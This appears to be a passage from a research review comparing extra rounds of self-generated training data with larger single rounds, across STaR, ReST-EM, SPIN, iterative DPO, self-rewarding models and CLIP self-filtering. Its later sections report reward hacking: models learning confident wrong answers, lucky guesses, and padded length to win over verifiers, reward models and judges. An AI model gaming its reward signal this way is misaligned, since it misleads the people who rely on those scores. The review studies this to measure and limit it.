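| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
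|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.5 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 64.8 |
| ReST-EM | 62.5 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.7 |
| HSIR | 62.5 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 71.3 |

After one round, HSIR matched ReST-EM's second-round result with about a third fewer training examples. Better selection in the first round therefore helped about as much as adding a second round without better selection.

Zhong and colleagues also ran five rounds with the smallest model on the medical questions. With STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because the model overfitted to easy examples. With HSIR, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round, which they take as a sign of an upper limit. The correction seems to delay that limit without removing it.

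### When harder second-round data help

The model may have little left to learn even from correct, well-balanced data. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of second-round data changes as the dataset grows. They had a 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, attempt each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times.

They cut each failed attempt halfway through, had the model continue from there five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. The training loss covers only the continuation, so the model learns to recover from a bad start without learning to write one.

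The second round applied the same procedure to attempts that the first round had failed to recover. The paper doesn't describe retraining the model between rounds, so this tests the value of harder examples rather than of a better model. The table shows the average over five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Training examples | First-round data only (%) | Both rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
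| 8,000 | 44.8 | 45.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.4 | 46.4 |

Adding second-round data raised three scores and lowered two with 8,000 examples, but raised all five with 10,000. Much of the difference comes from the first-round data, since using more of them alone lowered the average by 2.4 points, whereas using a larger mixture raised it by 1.3. Harder examples were evidently most useful once more first-round data would add little.

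The size of the benefit is uncertain because most of it comes from two years' AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each. At 10,000 examples, the gains were 7.1 and 10.0 points on those two tests and about 1 point on each of the others.

### Following the same model through three rounds

The average across several runs can rise in every round even if no single run keeps improving. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) therefore tracks separate lineages, each a chain of three rounds that starts from the same original model but uses a different random seed.

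The task is to predict what a Lua program prints. The model, Qwen3-4B, writes the programs and predicts their output without written reasoning, and an interpreter then runs them. The interpreter's output becomes the training answer, so the model can learn even from programs whose output it never predicts correctly.

In one early design, only one of four lineages improved at all three steps. Another improved twice and then fell, a third made no significant gain after the first round, and the fourth accepted no new model after the first. In a later design, two of the four succeeded. The models mispredicted 89% of their own programs in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the third, so they had much less to learn from them in the later rounds.

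The final design changed three things at once:

- A program joins the training pool if the model gets at least one of four predictions wrong. If each prediction is right with probability *p*, the chance of joining is 1 − *p*⁴, which is 94% at *p* = 0.5 and 34% at *p* = 0.9.
- The pool keeps earlier programs, and each round adds twice as many as the last: 300, then 600, then 1,200.
- Each round trains the original model afresh on the whole pool instead of continuing from the previous round.

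All four lineages then improved at every step on an exam of 889 programs. But Schröder had built this exam from programs the original model got wrong, so the score could hardly fall in the first round. He had also used the exam to guide the earlier designs. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, the first round's gain almost disappeared, with average accuracy rising only from 8.3% to 8.7%. The next two rounds still showed clear gains, to 13.8% and then 16.7%.

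The count of successful lineages is a noisy measure. When Schröder retrained the final models on identical data with new seeds, each new model differed from the original on 90 to 144 of the fresh exam's programs. One passed the statistical test for an improved round, although its training data were the same. The retrained models' average accuracy barely changed, so the averages on the fresh exam are better evidence than the increase in successful lineages from one of four to all four.

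Most of the gain didn't require a better model to write the programs. Schröder trained the original model once on 2,100 programs that it had written and mispredicted itself, as many as in the final pool. The resulting model scored 14.6%, 2.1 points below the three-round result (uncertainty interval −0.2 to 4.6 points). The later models may have chosen slightly more useful programs, but the experiment doesn't confirm this because the interval includes zero.

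The gain was also limited to answering immediately, without written reasoning. The original model could already solve at least 47% of the fresh exam when it reasoned in writing, and even after training, its immediate answers were far less accurate than its reasoned ones.

Useful programs also became harder to find. The share of proposed programs that met the entry rule fell from 84–93% in the first round to 61–71% in the second and 47–54% in the third. At the midpoints of these ranges, collecting 300 useful programs in the first round takes about 340 proposals, 600 in the second takes about 900, and 1,200 in the third takes about 2,400, so four times as many useful programs require about seven times as many proposals.

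### Which properties rose and which fell

The table compares the four experiments that tracked their data over several rounds. It leaves out variety because none of them measured how it changed between rounds.

| Data | Verifier | Correctness | Coverage of hard problems | Share still to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | Reference formula and its result | Rose | Not measured | Fell |
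| R-Zero's own problems | Majority vote | Fell | Rose | Not measured |
| Mathematics with images | Answer key | Final answers always right, reasoning shorter | Fell | Fell |
| Lua programs | Interpreter | Always right | Rose | Fell |

Correctness rose when the questions stayed the same and an outside check was available, and fell when the model labeled harder problems by voting among its own answers. Only the interpreter allowed the problems to get harder without making the labels less reliable. The share of examples the model could still learn from fell in all three experiments that measured it, including the one with the interpreter. Schröder's final design made up for this by generating far more programs in each round.

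## Another round against more of the first: the direct comparisons

Even if data improve from round to round, collecting them may not be worth the effort. To find out, researchers need a control that puts the same effort into first-round data, through more samples, more pairs or more passes. Few papers include one. The controls from 2023 and 2024 are early evidence, because they used models such as PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which had far more room to improve at school mathematics than current models do.

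### Three rounds or three times the samples

Singh and colleagues ran the cleanest early control, on competition mathematics with PaLM 2-L, the largest model they tested. They drew three times the usual number of solutions from the original model and trained once on the correct ones.

| Training data | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One round, 96 samples per problem | 40.3 |
| Two rounds, 32 samples per problem in each | 41.0 |
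| Three rounds, 32 samples per problem in each | 41.9 |

The single large round came last, although it used as many samples as all three rounds combined and 50% more than the first two. ReST-EM restarts from the original model every round, so training accumulated over earlier rounds can't explain the third round's lead. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of the data better than most.

The three rounds still include two extra fine-tuning runs, and the training sets may differ in size. If ReST-EM's usual cap of ten correct solutions per problem applied, the extra samples mattered only for problems with fewer than ten correct solutions among the first 32. If the cap rose to 30, the large round had more examples to train on.

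The gaps are small enough for chance to matter. The test set has 5,000 problems, so the standard error of a score near 41% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 percentage points. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0 point, and a gap of 1.6 points or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. But both models answered the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other missed affect the comparison. If those make up 20% of the test, the standard error falls to √(0.20/5000), or 0.6 points. The lead of three rounds would then be hard to attribute to the choice of test problems. The 0.7-point lead of two rounds is within the noise either way.

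Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. In another experiment, a single round on 4,000 of the mathematics questions did slightly worse than one on 2,000. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning results vary, but repeating the runs was too expensive.

The method raised PaLM 2-L's accuracy by 6.3 points in all, from about 35.6%. Even if the results are taken at face value, the single large round achieved about three quarters of that gain.

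The rounds did more than make the model give its most common answers more often. With a majority vote over 64 samples, the original model scored 44.0% and the trained model 48.8%. In the earlier voting example, training on the model's own majority answers could at best approach the score the original model would get from a very large vote. Here the answer key evidently provided a gain that voting couldn't, although this comparison doesn't separate the first round's contribution from that of later rounds.

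### A second round that did harm

In the programming experiments, by contrast, most of the improvement came in the first round. Singh and colleagues sampled 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from a collection called APPS. The second round lowered scores on the APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a separate programming test, while scores on the training problems kept rising.

They suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as the mathematics set. The second round in programming would have been a poor choice even if it had required no extra computation. Mathematics showed a milder version of the same pattern. Training scores rose by about the same amount in every round, but test scores improved only slightly after the first.

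### The same number of examples, split over rounds

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* compares additional rounds with a larger first dataset, keeping the total number of training examples equal. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on grade-school word problems. Each round trained the previous round's model on 2,000 correct solutions, which replaced the earlier data. For the control, the researchers trained the original model on 4,000 or 6,000 of its own first-round solutions.

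They also used CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with 1,000 examples per round and a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, as well as the first model. The table pairs the runs that used the same total number of examples.

| Task and model | Examples in all | Split over rounds (%) | All from the first round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, 2B | 4,000 | 56.0 (two rounds) | 54.8 |
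| Word problems, 2B | 6,000 | 56.9 (three rounds) | 51.6 |
| CodeContests, 2B | 2,000 | 1.00 (two rounds) | 0.71 |
| CodeContests, 2B | 4,000 | 1.14 (four rounds) | 0.56 |
| CodeContests, 9B | 2,000 | 7.6 (two rounds) | 7.1 |

Training in rounds did better in all five comparisons. Every run made one pass over its data, so the paired runs also had about the same amount of training. They differed in sampling, because each round drew ten new solutions to every training problem and used only a fraction of the correct ones.

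On word problems, the small model scored 41.9% before training and 52.5%, 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% after rounds one to four. The researchers tested it on 500 questions. With one attempt per question, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for a score near 55% and about 3.1 points for the difference between two independent scores. Testing both models on the same questions and averaging over several attempts makes the comparison more precise.

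The 1.2-point lead at 4,000 examples is therefore well within the noise. The 5.3-point lead at 6,000 is harder to attribute to noise, but much of it comes from the control, which fell by 3.2 points when it received 2,000 more correct solutions. That fall may itself be noise. The rounds lead by about 3 points on average across the two sizes.

CodeContests adds little evidence because its test has only 140 problems. A score of 1.14% corresponds to fewer than two of them, and the largest gap between the small model's paired runs corresponds to less than one. The five comparisons also share models and test questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate experiments would be.

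A stronger control would have been to train for several passes on the first 2,000 solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset can work far better than a single pass over a large one. Three draws of 2,000 solutions from the same set of problems include some questions more than once, with new solutions, so some of the rounds' advantage may come from repetition.

### Whether a better writer makes better data

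The same experiments also test more directly whether a stronger model writes more useful solutions. Gemma-2-9B solved 66.4% of the word problems before training, compared with 41.9% for the 2B model. The researchers trained the 2B model on correct solutions from each model.

| Training examples | Written by the 2B model (%) | Written by the 9B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| 2,000 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
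| 4,000 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| 6,000 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Over the four sizes, both columns average 52.4%. Using a much stronger model to write the solutions made no measurable difference once an answer key had removed the wrong ones and the number of examples was equal. Three rounds of self-training improved the model that writes the solutions far less than the step from 2B to 9B did. Better-written solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the gains in later rounds.

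One objection is that a model may learn more easily from its own style of writing, which could hide the advantage of the 9B model's solutions. Singh and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained PaLM 2-L on one solution to each of about 5,000 mathematics questions, it learned more from solutions it had written itself than from solutions written by people.

In Singh and colleagues' work, however, the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more from training on PaLM 2-L's final-round solutions than on solutions from its own rounds. They think this is because the larger model had solved more of the training questions. Matching the number of examples, as the Gemma experiments do, removes much of that advantage. The two results are compatible if a stronger model helps mainly by solving more problems, and if its correct solutions to problems both models can solve are about as useful as the weaker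 model's.

### Preference pairs and the moving reference model

Comparisons that use pairs of answers are harder to interpret, because the reference model usually changes along with the data. SPIN, the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, forms its pairs without a verifier. The chosen answer comes from an existing fine-tuning dataset and the rejected answer from the current model, so training uses the self-generated data as examples of what to avoid.

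The model therefore has nothing left to learn once its answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's. The paper describes the dataset's answers as human data and this limit as human performance, but the answers in the experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI models wrote.

If h(y) is the probability of an answer in the dataset and p_t(y) its probability under the current model, exact training would give

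$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)^{\,1-1/\beta}\; h(y)^{\,1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the model would match the dataset after one round. With β at 2, each round would halve the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale, so three rounds would cover seven eighths of it, the same as one round with β at 8/7. As in the earlier calculations for an ideal model, a better-chosen β could achieve anything that later rounds would. The experiment used a β of 0.1 for its first three rounds. At that value the formula overshoots the dataset, which suggests that real training stopped long before reaching this ideal solution.

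The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on UltraChat and used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The model's average score on six standard tests was 58.1% before SPIN, then 60.8%, 62.1%, 63.0% and 63.2% after each of the four rounds. In the control, the model trained for extra passes on the first round's pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes. Further passes helped only a little, and the score never reached the second round's result.

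The second round also had twice the data, because it combined 50,000 new pairs with the 50,000 old ones. Over the two rounds, the model trained on 300,000 pairs, counting repeats, which is equal to six passes over the first round's data. Generating data and training for the second round took 10.1 hours, enough time for between four and five more passes over the original pairs.

The new reference model may matter even more. In DPO and SPIN, a pair's weight in the update shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers relative to the reference. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.02 once the pair's margin, the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, reaches 4. Further passes over the same pairs then barely change the model. A new round makes the current model the reference, which resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5, even for the old pairs. First-round data may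 therefore appear exhausted only because the loss has flattened.

About three quarters of the second round's gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the score rose from 49.2% to 55.2%. Two of the six scores fell slightly.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with similar strengths and weaknesses in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, but they used an answer key to sort the model's own solutions into chosen and rejected. For each of about 7,500 grade-school word problems, they sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and formed up to ten pairs. In training, they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution to the DPO loss.

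| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| One round | 73.1 |
| One round, twice as many pairs | 74.8 |
| Two rounds | 78.0 |
| Three rounds | 81.1 |
| Four rounds | 81.6 |

Doubling the first round's pairs added 1.7 points, while a second round added 4.9. With 1,319 test questions, the difference between two independent scores in this range has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The second round's 3.2-point lead is therefore probably real, though it is less clear that better data caused it.

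The control changed only the number of pairs per problem, from ten to twenty. If these came from the same 30 samples, doubling the pairs less than doubled the number of different solutions. When a problem has 15 right and 15 wrong solutions, ten pairs can use 20 different solutions, but twenty pairs can use only 30, so some are repeated. A second round draws 30 new solutions for each problem.

The control may also have had too little training. Pang and colleagues limited each round to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 80,000 pairs. An ordinary round had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, so the limit allowed more than one full pass. If the same limit applied to the doubled set, training could cover at most about 70% of it, while two ordinary rounds could run for up to 10,000 steps.

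The second round also started from the first round's model and used it as the new reference. Pang and colleagues credit the gain to updating the model, meaning starting from the previous one. A control could separate the effect of the new data from that of the new starting point and reference by training the first-round model again on the first-round pairs, with that same model as the reference.

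The choice of loss mattered much more than the choice between more pairs and another round. On the same first-round pairs, DPO without the added fine-tuning loss reached 61.8%, 11.3 points less than with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone, which corresponds to a first round of STaR, reached 65.2%, and 66.9% with twice as much data. A developer who has tried only one loss may gain more from changing it than from running another round.

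Later rounds also produced fewer wrong answers. On multiple-choice science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many questions. Accuracy still rose, from 84.8% to 86.2% and then 86.7%. For the word problems, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 after the second round to try to get enough wrong solutions. The third and fourth rounds therefore differ from the first two in sampling temperature as well as in the model that wrote the data.

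*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varies how often the model writes new data, comparing DPO on answers that the starting model generated once with DPO on answers from a regularly updated model. On mathematics, every version with updates beat the fixed data "by a wide margin", and the advantage was similar on tasks without checkable answers. On checkable tasks, however, the length of the model's answers collapsed if the reference model stayed fixed while the data changed. New data may therefore work best with an updated reference model, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to the data alone.

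### Fresh data and what the model forgets

New data may also be worth collecting to protect a model's skills outside the trained task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared how much training on fixed and refreshed self-generated data damaged those skills. In the fixed version, the original model wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained on the correct ones for two passes. In the refreshed version, the latest model wrote new answers before every pass.

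They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters either to follow precise instructions or to answer MMLU questions, then tested each model on tasks outside its training, including mathematics and safety. Training on fixed data caused severe forgetting, while training on refreshed data caused little or none. For the smaller model, two passes over the fixed MMLU data lowered average accuracy on the other tasks by 14.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for online reinforcement learning, which constantly refreshes its data.

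The amount of training differed, because the refreshed version ran for as many passes as it needed to match a model trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy on the trained task is therefore weak evidence of whether fresh data are better for the same amount of training. The forgetting result is more convincing, since extra passes would normally increase forgetting.

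When Chen and colleagues trained on the fixed data with a tenth of the learning rate, the models forgot less but also learned less of the target task, even with training extended to ten passes.

The two versions use the same kind of data during the first pass, when the original model has written all the answers, so any difference must arise later or come from how the learning rate changes during training. Chen and colleagues explain it with a simple model in which one hump of a probability curve represents old skills and another represents the new task. Training on a fixed target first stretches the new hump and then draws probability away from the old one. Training on the model's own current outputs moves the new hump across and leaves the old one mostly unchanged. This explanation depends on the two humps being separate. When a single hump had to represent both the old skills and the new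 task, training on current outputs caused slightly more forgetting than training on a fixed target.

They also checked whether the KL penalty explained the low forgetting in reinforcement learning. Removing it made little difference, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. This supports their view that using fresh data is the main cause.

However, the training data don't have to come from the current version of the model. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues saved the answers that a model wrote as it improved over a complete run of reinforcement learning, then used this fixed dataset for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models gained slightly less on the target task than the model trained by reinforcement learning and forgot only slightly more. Some of the benefit of later data therefore seems to remain when a developer stores the data and trains on them afterward,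 as DeepSeek did when it retrained its base model.

### Retraining from scratch or carrying on

Another round can waste compute even when the later data are better. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) found this in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, using a loop where the model selects its training data but doesn't write them. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on 11.5 million pairs from the web, many with captions that don't describe the image. After each round, the model scores every pair by how well the caption matches the image, and the next round favours the highest-scoring pairs.

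In one experiment, the first model trained on the whole collection, and each later model trained from scratch on the 30% of pairs that the previous model had ranked highest. Each of the four models trained on 12.8 million examples, counting repeats. For comparison, another model trained on the unfiltered collection for as long as all four together.

| Model | Average over 38 tests (%) |
|---|---|
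| Round 1, unfiltered data | 13.5 |
| Round 2 | 14.6 |
| Round 3 | 15.4 |
| Round 4 | 15.6 |
| One run, four times as long, unfiltered data | 18.4 |

The selections improved at least until the third round. The models had the same amount of training, and repeated runs varied by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. But the long run on unfiltered data did much better than any of these models. The first three models affected the fourth only through the choice of its training data, so three quarters of the training went into models that the procedure then discarded. A restart in ReST-EM wastes much less training, because it returns to a fully trained base model and discards only a short fine-tuning run.

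When Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead kept training the same model on refreshed data, the rounds gave slightly better results. Each new mixture contained the whole collection, with the highest-scoring 30% or 40% counted twice. The next table compares runs of equal length, each with eight times as much training as one of the rounds above.

| Training data | Average over 38 tests (%) | ImageNet (%) |
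|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered throughout | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Refreshed each round, top 30% counted twice | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| Refreshed each round, top 40% counted twice | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Final 30% mixture from the start | 19.7 | 9.9 |

The differences in the overall average are too small to trust, since repeated runs varied by about one point. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points, so the improvement there is clear.

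A new model trained on the final mixture from the beginning did at least as well as one trained through all eight rounds. The benefit therefore came from the selected data rather than the order of training. But a developer has to run the rounds first to find the final mixture.

Comparing runs with equal training also leaves out the compute used for scoring. Each round trains on 12.8 million examples and scores 11.5 million. If training on an example takes three times as much compute as scoring it, scoring adds about 30% to the compute for each round. Doubling the length of the unfiltered run raised its average by only 0.6 points, from 18.4% to 19.0%, so using the extra compute for longer training might add about 0.2 points, which would cancel the 30% version's average lead. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers could do the scoring on older hardware they aren't using for training.

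### The results and their confounds

The table gives accuracy in per cent where the comparison has a single score. For the image–caption models, the comparison uses unfiltered data instead of first-round data.

| Experiment | More of the first round | Later rounds | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, mathematics | 40.3, with three times the samples | 41.0 after two, 41.9 after three | Number of fine-tuning runs, possibly dataset size |
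| Singh and colleagues, programming | No larger first round, but the ordinary one did better | Test scores fell in round two | Small set of training problems |
| SPIN | Levelled off below round two | 62.1 after two | Twice the data, new reference model |
| Pang and colleagues | 74.8, with twice the pairs | 78.0 after two | Samples, starting model, reference model, possibly training steps |
| *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, word problems | 54.8 with 4,000 examples, 51.6 with 6,000 | 56.0 after two, 56.9 after three | Samples drawn, repeated questions |
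| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | Improved on the starting model | Clearly better | Possibly the reference model |
| Chen and colleagues | Severe forgetting | Little or no forgetting | Number of passes |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues, from scratch | 18.4 | 15.6 after four | Cost of scoring, share of the data used |
| Nicolicioiu and colleagues, continued | 19.0 | 19.2 to 19.5 after eight | Cost of scoring |

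## What repeated selection does to the reward signal

Many comparisons in the previous section relied on answer keys, which rarely accept a wrong final answer. Reward models and models that judge their own outputs make more mistakes. Repeated rounds can magnify those mistakes, because the model trains on whatever the verifier accepts.

### How a 5% error rate can grow

Suppose a model answers half of its problems correctly, and its verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier keeps 500 right and 25 wrong, so 4.8% of the training examples are wrong. The effect of further rounds depends on why the verifier accepted those 25.

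If the wrong answers passed the verifier by chance, their share of the accepted answers shrinks as the model improves. A model that is right 90% of the time gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, of which about 5 pass, so the wrong share falls to 0.6%. If they passed because they have a feature in common that the verifier always accepts, such as a confident tone, every imitation also passes, and a model that copied the accepted answers exactly would keep the wrong share at 4.8%.

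The share of selected answers that are wrong but sound confident grows if a confident tone is easier to learn than the task. Learning to solve one problem may help little with the next, but a confident tone works on all of them. Suppose each round of training multiplies the ratio of right answers to rejected answers by 1.5, and the ratio of confident wrong answers to rejected answers by 3. The ratio of confident wrong answers to right answers then doubles each round.

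| Round | Right (%) | Wrong but accepted (%) | All accepted answers (%) | Wrong share of accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 63.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 12.3 | 74.0 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 23.8 | 83.3 | 28.6 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 40.2 | 90.6 | 44.4 |
| 6 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 95.4 | 61.5 |

The acceptance rate rises in every round, but accuracy peaks in the third and ends below its starting point. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would miss this decline.

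Real verifiers can start with far more errors. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judged 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to logic puzzles. It accepted 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones. Training on pairs it had labelled itself reduced its errors, at least at first. After one round, it accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones. The model solved 62% of the easier puzzles before training and 71% after. At those rates, about a third of the accepted solutions would be wrong in the first round and 11% in the second.

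### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Unsound reasoning, like the baker's lucky rounding, passes an answer key more often on some problems than on others. In the logic puzzles, for example, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, so a puzzle with *n* people has 2ⁿ possible answers. A random guess is right one time in four with two people and one time in 256 with eight.

If a model reasons soundly on half its attempts and guesses on the rest, guesses make up 20% of the accepted solutions to two-person puzzles and 0.4% of those to eight-person puzzles. The easy problems that supply most of the training data can therefore also supply most of the unsound reasoning. Guessing is also easy to learn, which may explain why answers to the hardest questions in Guo and colleagues' experiment shrank by more than half over five rounds.

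Some problems, such as proofs, have no short final answer to check, so a model that judges its own work has to assess the reasoning. When Gemma 3 4B trained on a mixture that included such problems, its score on a standard mathematics test rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. *On the Generalization Gap* suggests that the model accepted plausible but flawed reasoning when it checked its own work, though the change of problems may also have limited the gain.

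### The rise and fall of true reward

A reward model can give answers high scores for a feature that often accompanies quality, rather than for quality itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of training a language model against such a reward model for too long.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive, and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The paper then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the true reward.

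Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward gained is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β controls how quickly the gains turn into losses. Under reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, it peaks at 3.1 when *d* is about 10 and reaches zero at 28. The small reward model's score keeps rising well past the peak.

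Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before answers got worse. A larger language model exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the same curve.

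Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved true reward, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left it unchanged.

The problem also occurs when models are trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward.

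The formula also gives a prediction for repeated rounds. Suppose a developer trains a fresh reward model in each of *k* rounds, and each round covers a distance of *d*/*k*. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is *k* times the gain from one short round:

$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Using *k* rounds instead of one long round adds βd log *k*. In the example, three rounds would triple the peak, from 3.1 to 9.3. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds, and they did not test the assumptions.

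### New labels in every round

Three years later, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the process for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model again replaced the human labellers. In each round, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new language model. They varied three choices in this process.

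| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling slightly beat the latest round alone |
| Reward model | Latest only, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models, but combined scores did much better with larger ones |
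| Starting point for the language model | Original model, latest model, or a blend of weights | The original was most reliable, the latest failed to recover, and the blend improved steadily |

In the first round, true reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. With restarts from the original model, true reward stayed positive in the fourth round even at high divergence, whichever data the reward model used.

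The version that used only the latest labels improved greatly on the first round, although Wolf and colleagues ran it with only four random seeds. This version is the best test of whether later data are better, because its reward model learned from as many labels as in the first round and its language model restarted from the same point. The improvement therefore came from labelling a later model's answers, which are closer to the ones the reward model will have to score.

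Pooling also quadrupled the number of labels by the fourth round, so its extra advantage may come as much from the number of labels as from where the answers came from. A run with the same number of labels, all on the original model's answers, would separate the two effects.

Starting each round from the latest model worked badly because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model continued to do so in the next round. These runs overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average true reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, which left the later reward models with little to distinguish between. Blending the latest weights with earlier ones helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

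Gao and colleagues' prediction covers these runs because each round starts where the last one stopped. But the prediction assumes short rounds that end before much exploitation, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty. Stopping each round earlier might have brought the results closer to the prediction. Even with restarts and pooled data, improvements shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the language model and 70 or 160 million in the reward models.

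### Models that grade their own answers

A model that grades its own answers needs no new labels, and its grading might improve along with its writing. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of 5. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a pair for DPO training.

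| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement of its grades with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Score on mathematics, coding and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Score on other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |

(The paper calls these models iterations 1 to 3, but the first had trained only on the starting examples.)

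The win rate doubled while answers became 2.3 times as long. GPT-4 judged the answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get better ratings. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which makes it less likely that the gain comes entirely from how GPT-4 rates answers, but they didn't control for length there either.

The judge's growing agreement with human rankings is the best evidence that the judge can improve too, because the later rounds added no new grading examples. However, people wrote the answers in those rankings. During training, the judge chooses among the model's own answers, which grow longer over the rounds, so it could get better at ranking human answers while still rewarding padding in the model's.

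### Length bias in later work

Later papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used an outside reward model to form the pairs. Without a length penalty, answers after three rounds were almost three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate. A penalty kept length down, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length is probably only one of the features that training exploits.

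*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the model to judge answers as well as write them. This brought its judgments closer to GPT-4's than those of a self-rewarding model, but the method still needed a separate control on length. Without this control, answers got longer and the raw win rate rose, but the length-controlled win rate fell. Since GPT-4 itself favors longer answers, closer agreement with it is weak evidence that the model's judgments are no longer biased toward length.

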